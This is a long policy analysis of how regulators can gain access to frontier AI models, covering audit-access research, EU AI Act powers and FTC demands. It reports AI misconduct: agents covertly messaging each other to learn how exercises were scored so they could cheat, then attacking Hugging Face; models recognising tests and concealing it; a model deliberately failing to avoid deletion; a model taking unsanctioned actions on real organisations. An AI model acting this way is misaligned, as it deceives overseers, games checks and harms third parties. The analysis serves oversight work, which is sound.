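Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tried to measure how much access an audit needs. They trained a small neural network, called a *probe*, to simulate an auditor. For each of three audit tasks, they varied how far into the audited model the probe had access, how many of the model's responses it could use, and how large the probe was, as a stand-in for the auditor's computing power.

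The probe's first task was to estimate a *fairness gap*, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 models to make yes-or-no predictions for this test. With a reasonably large probe, going from 4 queries to 100 cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, on a scale where the gap runs from 0 to 1. Using a larger probe cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, but seeing inside the model cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is calculated from the model's answers, so an auditor who can see enough of them doesn't need much else.

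Access mattered far more when the developer was cheating. In the manipulation task, the auditor asked about one input, and a dishonest developer sometimes returned the model's response to a different input, chosen to reverse the answer while looking plausible. Goyal and colleagues scored the probe by how often it would rate a manipulated response as more suspicious than an honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A probe that saw only the final answers stayed at about 0.5 regardless of how many queries or how much computing power it had. Adding the model's raw numerical score raised the result by 0.08, and adding the internal layer nearest the output raised it by another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input added 0.05. The resulting average of about 0.69 is still poor. Using more than about 100 queries per model brought little further benefit.

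The lie-detection tests used four published language models with 24 to 72 billion weights, and transcripts in which the model was instructed either to tell the truth or to deceive. On the same 0.5-to-1 scale, a probe with 3,000 transcripts but no access to the internal layers scored 0.90. A probe with 100 transcripts and access to one layer scored 0.92, and one with 3,000 transcripts and access to one layer scored 0.98. Access to the first layer raised the score by 0.13 on average, and each further layer raised it by 0.01 or less. Making the probe 25 times larger raised the score by at most 0.035 when it had 3,000 transcripts.

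These results help show what kind of information each question needs, but they are weaker evidence about frontier models. The fairness and manipulation tests used tiny classifiers with five inputs and, going by the sizes of their layers, fewer than a thousand weights each. The lie detectors were used on much more realistic models, but their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lie they hadn't been trained on. For two of the models, the detectors were close to guessing on one of those kinds. Extra transcripts often slightly lowered the scores on unfamiliar kinds of lie, probably because the detectors had learned the peculiarities of one kind. None of the tasks tested a dangerous ability such as hacking.

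Goyal and colleagues conclude that auditors and companies can sometimes trade one resource for another, such as running more queries instead of examining the model's internals. Charnock and colleagues are more doubtful. They give the example of a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour, and say it is very hard to find by prompting even with all the training data. The manipulation results support them on the point that matters most to a regulator, which is that no number of extra queries helps if the developer controls which answers come back. This is a weakness of powers like the CMA's, under which the firm's own staff run the test.

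### The outside inquiry into the Hugging Face attack

Goyal and colleagues also describe how little authority outside investigators had after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. In the only external investigation, three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for six days on seven questions agreed beforehand. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. The attack didn't trigger mandatory reporting under California's law on frontier models, because the law defines reportable incidents narrowly.

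The investigators' own account is Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that about 1,200 *agents*, copies of models working through hacking exercises on their own, had discovered how to leave each other messages in a shared software store, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how OpenAI scored the exercises so that they could cheat.

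Their account confirms the terms that Goyal and colleagues list, but OpenAI appears more cooperative in it than the list suggests. OpenAI originally invited them for two days in late July. It invited them back twice in August after they pointed out gaps in the data, and arranged for them to question nine of its researchers. On the first two visits they worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. On the third they received nearly 1,200, selected by a broader search. They substantially revised their report after each return visit.

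This is a problem for anyone drafting a compulsory order. An order that listed the obvious evidence on the first day would probably have produced the 285 transcripts, and OpenAI could have complied in full. The investigators learned what to ask for only by working with what they had. A competition authority can send further requests, but each takes weeks and has to state its purpose again.

The main model was unavailable because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the attack, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either. These measures may well have been sensible, but they prevented outsiders from testing whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The agreed questions didn't cover that anyway, or OpenAI's safeguards, or how the behaviour arose in training. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation, including root causes,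 could take weeks or months. A regulator would want something like the Commission's retention order to X, extended to the model itself.

Wijk and colleagues say that OpenAI made no redactions important to their conclusions beyond those marked in the report. It did limit them to thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, and it removed some details of how it had trained the main model. They also acknowledge that they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions, though they stand by their findings. A regulator with compulsory powers doesn't need to be invited back. This seems a better argument for compulsion than the six days, since OpenAI extended the time when the researchers asked for more data.

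METR had even less access when it wrote Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The reviewers worked from a single internal document, and Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review, but did neither. They thought Anthropic was probably right to call the risk low, but described its report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" (behaviour that the developer doesn't intend). Examples missing from the public version made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it had appeared. Any authority with an ordinary power to demand documents could have learned as much, but it couldn't have tested whether the monitoring worked.

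### Models that recognise a test

An evaluator with deep access can still draw the wrong conclusion if the model behaves differently under test. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Alignment evaluations check whether a model behaves as its developer intends, for example whether it cheats when it has the chance. When UK AISI tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026).

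The 96% figure doesn't by itself mean that the test results are wrong, because a model that was just as suspicious in ordinary use might behave the same way in both. There is thin evidence that behaviour does change. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to cheat. It cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% after peralice added a sentence to the prompt saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same sentence reduced its predecessor's cheating only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used a single task, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

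Models don't reliably say when they suspect they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy research institute IAPS, reports that in AISI's tests Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. The figures for its predecessor were 72% and 11%. Officials who only read a model's answers would therefore miss most of this awareness, and Apollo Research (2026) expects more capable models to hide it better. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in AISI's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than they had anticipated.

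White-box access helps evaluators detect when a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal state to review transcripts of its own tests, and found that Mythos 5.2's awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of them. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%. But cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. Without that estimate, outsiders can't correct the test results for evaluation awareness.

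Regulators faced this problem in 2015, when it emerged that software in Volkswagen's diesel cars recognised official emissions tests and turned the pollution controls up to full only during the tests. American regulators then told carmakers to expect tests that resembled ordinary driving. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, but a language model can learn to spot tests without its developer wanting it to, so threatening the developer with fines may not remove the behaviour.

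A regulator's simple tests are among the easiest for a model to recognize. A fixed list of prompts, drafted by lawyers to satisfy the rules on specificity, won't look much like a customer asking for help with a spreadsheet. Making tests realistic takes time and, ideally, chat logs from real use, which raise privacy problems. Recognizing a test distorts the results most when the question is how a model tends to behave. Hacking tests are less affected, because a model can't fake a successful break-in by knowing that it is being tested, but it could still fail on purpose. IAPS describes a model that worked out the correct answers and then submitted a failing score to avoid being deleted, though nobody had told it to preserve itself.

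### What deeper access costs

The most dangerous thing a regulator could ask for is a copy of the weights. At one byte per weight, a model the size of Kimi K3 takes up 2.8 terabytes, which is about half the size of the search data the Commission collected in Google Shopping and fits on one portable drive. After the OCC's email breach, developers have reason to doubt that an agency could keep such a copy safe. A thief could fine-tune away the model's refusals, and an agency holding weights from several developers would be a more tempting target than any one developer.

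The agency would gain little from having its own copy of the model, because evaluators can do almost everything at AL3 on the developer's machines. The best reason to want a copy is distrust of the developer, because officials who run the model themselves know that nobody is replacing its answers. *Secure enclaves*, protected hardware that lets two parties compute together without revealing their secrets, might eventually give the same assurance. Charnock and colleagues say that such tools still need to handle large computations more efficiently, and that enclaves require all parties to be online at once.

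Leaving the weights in place doesn't remove every risk. Evaluators who can see the probabilities a model assigns to each word can work out details such as its size, and those who can see activations may be able to reconstruct parts of the weights. Staff who evaluate several developers could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Their notes would also be dangerous, because a list of prompts that defeat a model's safeguards is useful to the people the safeguards are meant to stop. The usual protections are accounts that expire, logs of who opened what, and rooms where people can read documents but not take them away. These are reasonably effective. Developers sometimes overstate the problem. As Goyal and colleagues point out, even ordinary API access, which developers sell to the public, can let people extract training data or train a rival model on the answers.

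Good evaluations also need money and people. The three investigators at OpenAI used about $400,000 of computing credits in six days, mostly to analyse records. That is much less than the £2.5 million an average FCA expert review costs, but OpenAI supplied the credits for free and repeatedly raised the limits on how fast the investigators could use them. A regulator might not want to depend on the company for either.

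A regulator would also have to decide which AI to use to read the transcripts. Many of them ran to millions of tokens, so Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model that accounted for about 5% of the attackers, do much of the reading. It made mistakes that they didn't catch for some time, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them deliberately. A regulator could avoid that conflict of interest by using another company's model, but that would mean giving one developer's secrets to its competitor.

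Officials who run tests themselves also have to contain them, and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has already failed to do so. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a hacking exercise in which AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access and Anthropic's usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations.

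UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations and resumed most of its testing about two months later, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). By then it had tightened its controls on internet access, begun monitoring tests as they ran, and reassessed how it designs them. Several of its teams worked on the changes, with support from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. AISI is a specialist body that had been running such tests for years, so a competition authority starting from scratch would probably find containment harder.

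## What does the EU AI Act allow the Commission to do with a model?

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had an explicit legal power to test general-purpose AI models itself. The AI Act's duties on *providers*, the companies that put these models on the market, had already applied for a year, but until then the AI Office could only ask providers to cooperate. The act also covers providers based outside the EU, according to the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). They have to answer the Commission themselves or through a representative.

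### From questions to a recall

The Commission normally starts by asking for documents. *Article 91*, in the European Commission's online text of the act, lets it ask a provider for the technical documentation that the act requires the provider to keep, and for anything else it needs to check compliance. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and the possible fines. Unlike competition law, Article 91 has no simple requests that a firm may decline, so a provider that ignores any request risks a fine.

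*Article 92*, in the same European Commission text, allows the AI Office to evaluate a model in two situations. It can check compliance if the information it obtained under Article 91 is insufficient. It can also evaluate a model with systemic risk to investigate that risk, "in particular" after a qualified alert, a formal warning from the scientific panel of independent experts that advises the office.

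A compliance check is closer to an investigation, and a provider can delay it by answering questions fully. An inquiry into systemic risk is closer to supervision, because it requires neither a suspected breach nor an unsatisfactory answer. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the panel's alert as a condition, but the Act's words "in particular" suggest that the office can act without one.

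The AI Office must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, but doesn't need its consent. The Commission can then request access to the model through APIs or other technical means, including source code, and must state its purpose and reasons. European courts have annulled demands in competition cases because their stated purpose was vague. Finding out whether a model can break into company networks would be a lawful purpose under the AI Act, but not under Regulation 1/2003, because it has nothing to do with competition.

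Before requesting access, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider about its internal tests and safeguards. A provider can't insist on one, but officials will often want it to help them decide what to request. The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack learned which records to ask for only after seeing the first batch. However, the dialogue also gives the provider early notice of what interests officials.

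Under *Article 93*, the Commission can act on its findings by asking a provider to comply with its basic duties, restrict a model's sale, withdraw it or recall it. It can also ask for measures to reduce a systemic risk, but only if an Article 92 evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". Alarming internal documents wouldn't be enough, so the AI Office has a practical reason to run evaluations. Oddly, the article doesn't attach the same condition to a recall, although a court would surely expect strong evidence for one.

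A provider of a model with systemic risk can also offer commitments during a dialogue. If the Commission makes them binding, it can declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this to the commitments procedure in competition law, which the Commission used to close its Amazon case. Accepting commitments saves years of litigation, but some providers may offer them mainly to avoid an evaluation.

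### The price of refusing

*Article 101*, in the European Commission's text, caps the fine for every kind of breach at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and expressly applies this cap to a provider that fails to give access for an evaluation. Christoph gives a lower maximum for denying access, 1% of worldwide turnover or €7.5 million, which matches a cap in Article 99 for misleading answers about AI systems.

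For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine under the AI Act is €600 million, compared with €200 million for obstruction under Regulation 1/2003. Competition law also allows daily penalties, which would take about five months to make up the difference. Article 101 of the AI Act mentions periodic penalty payments but sets no rate, so the Commission would have a weak legal basis for imposing daily penalties. A provider that had already paid the maximum fine might see little reason to comply unless the Commission also threatened to restrict sales of its model.

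To fine a provider for withholding access to its model, the Commission has to show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. This should be easier than fining a provider for testing its model half-heartedly, because officials who run the evaluation themselves need to prove only that the provider withheld access.

### Access on an employee's terms

The implementing regulation that the European Commission adopted in July 2026 requires each access decision to specify the tools, components and conditions, and lets the decision set minimum speeds and capacity. The Commission can ask for every level of access that the provider gives its own employees, or more. It can also ask to inspect and change the model's state while officials are using the model. That amounts to white-box access, the deepest of the three levels that Charnock and colleagues proposed.

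The provider must also ensure that no technical or other constraint "materially" impedes the evaluation. An ordinary customer account with strict usage limits would clearly not meet this requirement. It is less certain how the requirement applies to refusals. If the provider's researchers use a version of the model that doesn't refuse dangerous requests, employee-level access should include it. If no such version exists, the Commission would have to argue that the refusals are a constraint and that the provider must build a version without them.

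The Commission can require a provider to switch off logging that would record officials' activity, as far as the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality require. Otherwise, the provider might read the test questions in the logs and train its next model on them. Even without logs, the provider still controls the machines and could cheat by substituting another model's answers. Switching off logs also creates a safety risk, because logs help a developer notice that a model has escaped from a test. They were the main evidence about the Hugging Face attack. If officials had logging switched off, they would need to monitor the model and keep records themselves.

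Article 92 mentions source code but not weights, which appear only in the implementing regulation. An implementing regulation can fill in the details of a law but can't extend it, so a provider might argue that the Commission has exceeded its powers. That argument looks weak if officials examine the weights on the provider's machines, because Article 92's phrase "further appropriate technical means" is broad. It would be much stronger against a demand for a copy of the weights, which the Commission would struggle to justify if it could do the same work on site.

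The rules don't specify who pays for the computing used in an evaluation. A provider that has to meet a minimum capacity will presumably bear much of the cost, and might argue that a long evaluation is disproportionate for that reason.

### Outside experts

The Commission can appoint independent experts to run an evaluation. It can choose them from the scientific panel or through an open call or a procurement procedure, and it can keep a standing list. Before appointing an expert, it has to consider the expert's security arrangements, any ownership or staff shared with a provider, and contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. The provider can object to an expert but can't choose one. In British skilled person reviews, the firm usually appoints the expert.

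The independence rules could exclude some of the best candidates, because organisations with experience of testing frontier models usually gained it by working with developers. A recent contract with a developer doesn't automatically disqualify a candidate, since the Commission only has to take it into account. But if the Commission applies the rules strictly, it will have few experts to choose from, and Christoph already describes the pool as thin.

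### Emergency orders and the case file

The Commission can use its powers over models before it opens formal proceedings. In urgent cases it can also order interim measures at that stage, including keeping a model off the market. To order them, it must have initial evidence that the provider has broken the act, and there must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the act protects. Regulation 1/2003 gives the Commission a similar power but requires the damage to be irreparable as well as serious.

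A provider would have good reason to challenge such an order. Articles 91 to 93 don't mention interim measures, and the Commission based its regulation on clauses that let it set detailed arrangements for evaluations and for proceedings that may lead to fines. A power to block a product seems to go beyond such arrangements. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model's sale.

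If the Commission intends to impose a fine, it sends the provider its preliminary findings and the documents mentioned in them, with confidential material removed. The provider's reply can't exceed 50 pages, not counting annexes. Outside lawyers, economists and technical experts whom the provider names in advance can see the rest of the file, but they can't share its contents with the provider. In an ordinary competition case, the company itself can read most of the file.

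These limits protect other companies' secrets and might let the Commission reuse its tests. But they may also prevent the engineers who built the model from seeing all the evidence, even though they are best placed to spot a flaw in an evaluation. A court might have to decide whether a provider can properly defend itself against a test score without seeing the whole test.

### What came from competition law

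Much of this procedure resembles competition law, including the reasoned requests, preliminary findings, binding commitments and time limits, but the power to operate the product is new. The Commission has five years to impose a fine, and each request for information or access restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years. But the drafters left out some of the Commission's strongest investigative powers, and the Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 set of amendments, restored them only for AI *systems*, the finished products that people use.

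| | Regulation 1/2003 | AI Act: models | AI Act: systems under Article 75a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must answer questions | Suspects, customers and competitors | The model's provider | Companies responsible for the system |
| Can officials test the product? | Not expressly | Yes, including its internals | They can order access to the system and explanations of it |
| Unannounced inspections | Yes | No | Yes, at premises in the EU |
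| Orders to preserve evidence | Not expressly | Not expressly | Yes |

The Commission therefore can't raid a developer's offices under the articles on models, but it may be able to do so because of the developer's chatbot. The European Commission's text of *Article 75* gives the AI Office sole responsibility for most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and for systems that form part of a very large platform or search engine. ChatGPT qualifies on both grounds, since OpenAI develops its model and the Commission has designated the chatbot as a very large search engine.

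Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75a*, officials who inspect the providers of these systems have much the same powers as in a competition inspection, and national judges can review the use of force only to the same limited extent. Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers* had already described the powers in a draft as comparable to those in competition law. The power to inspect without notice comes from *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019), a law on product safety checks, which allows "unannounced on-site inspections and physical checks of products".

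These inspections would have limited value for studying a frontier model. They don't cover offices in San Francisco, and they must concern whether a system complies with the rules on systems. Some of those rules don't apply yet. For example, certain users of high-risk systems don't have to assess the effects on fundamental rights until December 2027.

The AI Office can use what it collects for any purpose under the AI Act, including enforcing the rules on models. Regulation 1/2003 is stricter and limits the use of evidence to the purpose of the original inspection. If inspectors examining a chatbot found emails about a dangerous ability in the model behind it, the office could probably use them. The *Deutsche Bahn* ruling suggests that a court would be less likely to allow this if the chatbot had only been a pretext.

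The Commission can order a company to keep data and documents about an AI system, but it has no express power to make a provider keep a model working until officials have tested it. This gap may matter more in practice, as OpenAI's deactivation of the main model in the Hugging Face attack suggests.

### What national authorities can see

National regulators enforce most of the act's rules on *high-risk* AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Under Article 74, they get full access to the documentation and to the data that the provider used to train and test the system. They can see the source code only if they need it to judge whether the system meets the act's requirements, and only after tests and audits based on the data and documentation have been exhausted or proved insufficient.

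The Commission can ask for a general-purpose model's source code without exhausting other methods first, although it can evaluate the model's compliance only after the provider's answers have proved insufficient. National authorities face a stricter rule on source code, which is rather awkward because a conventional scoring program's code usually shows much more about how it works than a frontier model's does.

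National authorities can't use Article 92 themselves. If a French regulator investigating a recruitment tool can't get information about the American model behind it, the regulator can ask the AI Office, which then has 30 days to supply whatever it considers relevant. The office could run an evaluation to help, but the regulator has no right to one.

### Getting access to Mythos

Before August, the Commission had to negotiate for access to models. According to Blockport's *EU in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic over model access*, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that OpenAI had been the first to offer direct access to its newest model. He described the talks with Anthropic as constructive, but they hadn't yet led to an offer of access.

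By June Anthropic had offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to Mythos, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The UK AI Security Institute had tested a preview version in April, also by agreement, so a lack of legal power can't fully explain the EU's delay. The institute had spent years testing models and building relationships with developers. Anthropic may also have been warier of the Commission, which was about to gain the power to fine it.

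The offer went to an agency that supports the Commission on cybersecurity but doesn't enforce the AI Act. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told a member of the European Parliament in a written answer that requests for information and, where necessary, access to models would "become mandatory" in August.

### The first information requests

The Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, reports that the Commission also asked providers of systemic-risk models about their additional duties. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the requests covered cybersecurity,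 safety and copyright.

Virkkunen didn't name the recipients. She said the Commission hadn't written to every provider because it had already been in close contact with some of them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). In May, Christoph had argued that early requests to every signatory of the EU's code of practice would make supervision routine, while waiting for an accident would make the AI Office look reactive. The Commission took a course between these two, sending requests to only some providers.

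The letters were titled "Simple request for information", a term from competition law. A recipient might wrongly conclude from this that it could decline to answer without risking a fine. The Commission may have meant only to signal a friendly first step, but it would be wise to drop the title before fining anyone for not answering.

The summer's accidents led the Commission to ask more pointed questions. Its officials were in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic by 31 July (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). According to a Euronews report described in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Virkkunen told the scientific panel on 9 October that the first requests to leading providers asked, among other things, whether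 models run in environments they can't break out of.

In a further request in November, the Commission asked both companies how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, a trend that the UK institute has measured. By 6 December the Commission was "currently assessing" the replies, and formal investigations could open that month (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

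### Why there has been no evaluation yet

There is no public sign that the Commission has used Article 92. In an open letter that Uuk summarised in late November, campaign groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament urged EU leaders to follow up the information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. Their call for evaluations suggests that they did not know of any.

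The Commission has probably had legal grounds for an evaluation since August, because the systemic risks that the act covers include loss of control and hacking. Under Article 92, it can also evaluate a model to assess compliance if the information it gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. The companies' voluntary documents didn't count because they weren't gathered under Article 91, but the Commission can use this second ground if the replies it is now assessing are insufficient.

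An evaluation might also reveal less about the accidents than officials want to know. Testing a model in December doesn't show how well its developer contained it in July. Logs and staff interviews are better evidence of that. The Commission can obtain the logs under Article 91, but its powers over models don't include compelling interviews.

Staffing is another constraint. In June the AI Office had more than 140 employees, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds, according to Pisonero Hernández. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the EU was expanding the office, and Mätzler notes that it has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. The policy group Pour Demain recommends having at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models alone, according to Christoph. The AI Office now also has to supervise many AI systems, so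 the safety unit may have to divide its time.

Judging by what three researchers learned about the Hugging Face attack in six days, forty people could run a few serious evaluations a year, particularly with outside experts. But testing every major release in depth would need a much larger staff or much more reliance on developers' own tests.

### Does the act cover a model still in testing?

OpenAI and Anthropic may have a more basic objection. According to Constantin, lawyers argue that the act's research exemption covers the summer's accidents because they happened during testing. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on models and systems before companies release them. The aim is to avoid undermining research, according to Recital 25, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu. The act's definition of a general-purpose AI model, quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's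 *Recital 97*, also excludes models used for research or prototyping before they reach the market.

The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. This exception appears to be about planned trials, such as trying out a medical system in a hospital, so a court would have to stretch it to cover an agent that breaks out of a simulated network and into a real company.

Apollo Research has argued that the act can apply once a company starts using an AI system internally, or once people in the EU use the system's output. On this reading, the act would cover some unreleased models that a developer's own engineers already rely on. It would help the Commission less with an accident during testing, before any internal use. Recital 97 also weakens the Commission's case, because it says the duties on models shouldn't apply to purely internal processes that aren't essential to serving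 customers and don't affect people's rights.

The Commission has a better argument for its information requests. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks that may come from a model's development, sale or use, and to ensure adequate cybersecurity. How a company contains its tests is relevant to whether it meets those duties for the models it already sells. Euractiv reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face hack under the AI Act. The notification makes it harder for OpenAI to argue that the act is irrelevant, though the company may have reported the hack as a precaution.

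These arguments are much stronger for letting the Commission ask about laboratory practices than for letting it test an unreleased model. Article 92 applies to general-purpose AI models, and the definition seems to exclude a model that is still in development. On that reading, the Commission could demand employee-level access as soon as a model goes on sale in Europe, but not before. It could still ask for voluntary early access, and a provider that refused would know it might receive a formal demand on release day.

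## Could a US agency compel access to a frontier model today?

No US statute expressly lets a federal agency test frontier models, as the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission do once a model is on sale. An agency that wanted to compel a test would have to rely on laws written for other purposes. The FTC has gone furthest, but so far it has asked only for documents and testimony.

### The October 2026 demands

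The FTC launched its investigation in summer 2026 and has confirmed that it concerns possible violations of consumer protection law (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). By the end of September, the investigation also covered METR, the research group whose staff had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack (Capelouto and Gold, 2026, *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*). On 14 October, the agency sent civil investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic. Each is more than 50 pages long and asks for documents about security incidents and safeguards, marketing materials, and privacy policies (Curi, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI, Anthropic over consumer harms*).

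Under consumer protection law, the FTC can act against deceptive practices, which mislead customers about something that matters to them. It can also act against unfair practices, which cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh. Hugging Face was a bystander, not a customer misled by OpenAI, so deception looks like the easier theory for the FTC to use. The FTC could use the marketing materials to compare what the companies told customers about safety with their incident records.

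That theory also limits the FTC to tests that bear on something the developer has told its customers. But frontier developers publish long safety reports with many statements about what their models will and won't do, so many tests could qualify.

On 26 October the FTC sent demands for Anthropic executives to testify, and a spokesperson said that individuals at other AI companies had also received demands (Curi, 2026, *FTC demands Anthropic execs testify in probe*). The agency plans to send demands to more organisations. The European Commission can't compel a model's provider to testify like this.

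OpenAI said it would "engage constructively with the FTC", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*. The FTC demanded testimony on the day Anthropic was pitching investors on going public. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and force changes to its models' design, and it warned in its filing for the share sale that it would probably keep attracting disproportionate government scrutiny. Anthropic could try to turn that complaint into a retaliation claim like Media Matters's, but the claim would be hard to prove because the FTC made a similar demand to OpenAI.

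A company normally has 20 days to petition the FTC to limit or withdraw a demand, and the agency generally publishes these petitions. No petition from either developer was publicly known by early December. This is only weak evidence that they accept the demands, because FTC staff can extend the deadline during negotiations.

### Earlier demands to AI companies

The FTC first sent OpenAI a civil investigative demand in 2023. The 20-page document asked whether the company had mishandled personal data or harmed people's reputations, since ChatGPT sometimes invented damaging claims about real individuals. It also asked how OpenAI trained its models, how it assessed their risks before release, and what it knew about a bug that had exposed some subscribers' payment details. OpenAI had to describe its testing, but the FTC didn't ask to test the models itself. The agency doesn't appear to have brought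 a case over it.

In November 2023 the FTC approved a ten-year resolution that made it easier for staff to use civil investigative demands in investigations of AI products. Its next two big requests to AI developers were special report orders under section 6(b). In January 2024 it ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to explain their investments and partnerships. A staff report a year later found that the deals could give cloud companies sensitive technical and business information about the developers they backed.

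The other study was about companion chatbots. In September 2025 the FTC sent orders to seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies, asking how they measured, tested and monitored harm to children and teenagers. Anyone could have opened an account and tested these chatbots, but the FTC wanted to know what the companies had found, which outsiders couldn't learn that way.

In all these cases the agency asked only for answers and documents, which are lower levels of access. It may not have needed more, because the companies' records were the best evidence of what they knew, and consumer protection cases often depend on what a company knew.

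### Could a model be a "tangible thing"?

The FTC can make a company submit "tangible things", a term Congress left undefined. In its procedural rules, the agency claims the power to require documents, electronic media and other tangible things for "inspection, copying, testing, or sampling". The federal rules for civil lawsuits use the same four terms, and they let each side test the other's evidence. If a drive containing a model's weights is a tangible thing, the FTC could argue that it may demand the drive and test what is on it.

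The Supreme Court interpreted a similar phrase in *Yates v. United States* (2015), where prosecutors had used a law against destroying any "tangible object" to convict a fisherman who had his crew throw undersized grouper overboard. Four justices read the phrase as covering only objects that people can use to record or preserve information, and a fifth agreed that it didn't cover fish. A drive full of model weights would count even on the four justices' narrow reading. The FTC might not need the phrase at all, because the FTC Act's definition of documentary material covers electronic files.

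This argument supports the most dangerous kind of access better than the safer kinds. A copy of the weights is a thing that a company can submit, but two weeks of supervised access through an API is not. An agency that followed the wording closely would therefore demand the weights even when less intrusive access could answer its question. A judge might well refuse to enforce a demand for something so valuable when that alternative existed. The FTC would also need computers to run the model and security to guard it.

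Developers would say that this treats a power to collect evidence as a power to run experiments. The statute requires the FTC to describe the things it wants and set a date by which the company can assemble and submit them, which suggests that those things must already exist and be identifiable in advance. An agency can't expand its statutory power by writing a broader rule, and since *Loper Bright*, judges have to decide for themselves what the statute allows. Congress has also been explicit when it wanted officials to examine property, as in the Defense Production Act.

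### Could the FTC order a report on a test?

The FTC can also demand "written reports". It might order a developer to run a fixed set of prompts and file a report on the answers, which would be the fifth rung, a test run by the firm. The Supreme Court accepted in *Morton Salt* that companies may have to write new reports for the FTC, and the phrase "written reports" does not itself limit them to facts that already exist.

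The agency's history with cigarettes gives this reading some support. From 1967 the FTC ran a laboratory in which machines smoked cigarettes and measured the tar and nicotine. After it closed the laboratory in 1987, the industry's own laboratory did the testing and the FTC used compulsory orders to collect the results. But the manufacturers were already producing the figures, so the FTC was only collecting existing results. The tests were also misleading. "Light" cigarettes had holes in their filters that diluted the smoke in the machine, but smokers covered the holes with their fingers or lips and inhaled more deeply. The FTC withdrew its guidance on the method in 2008. AI evaluators have a similar problem when a model behaves differently under test.

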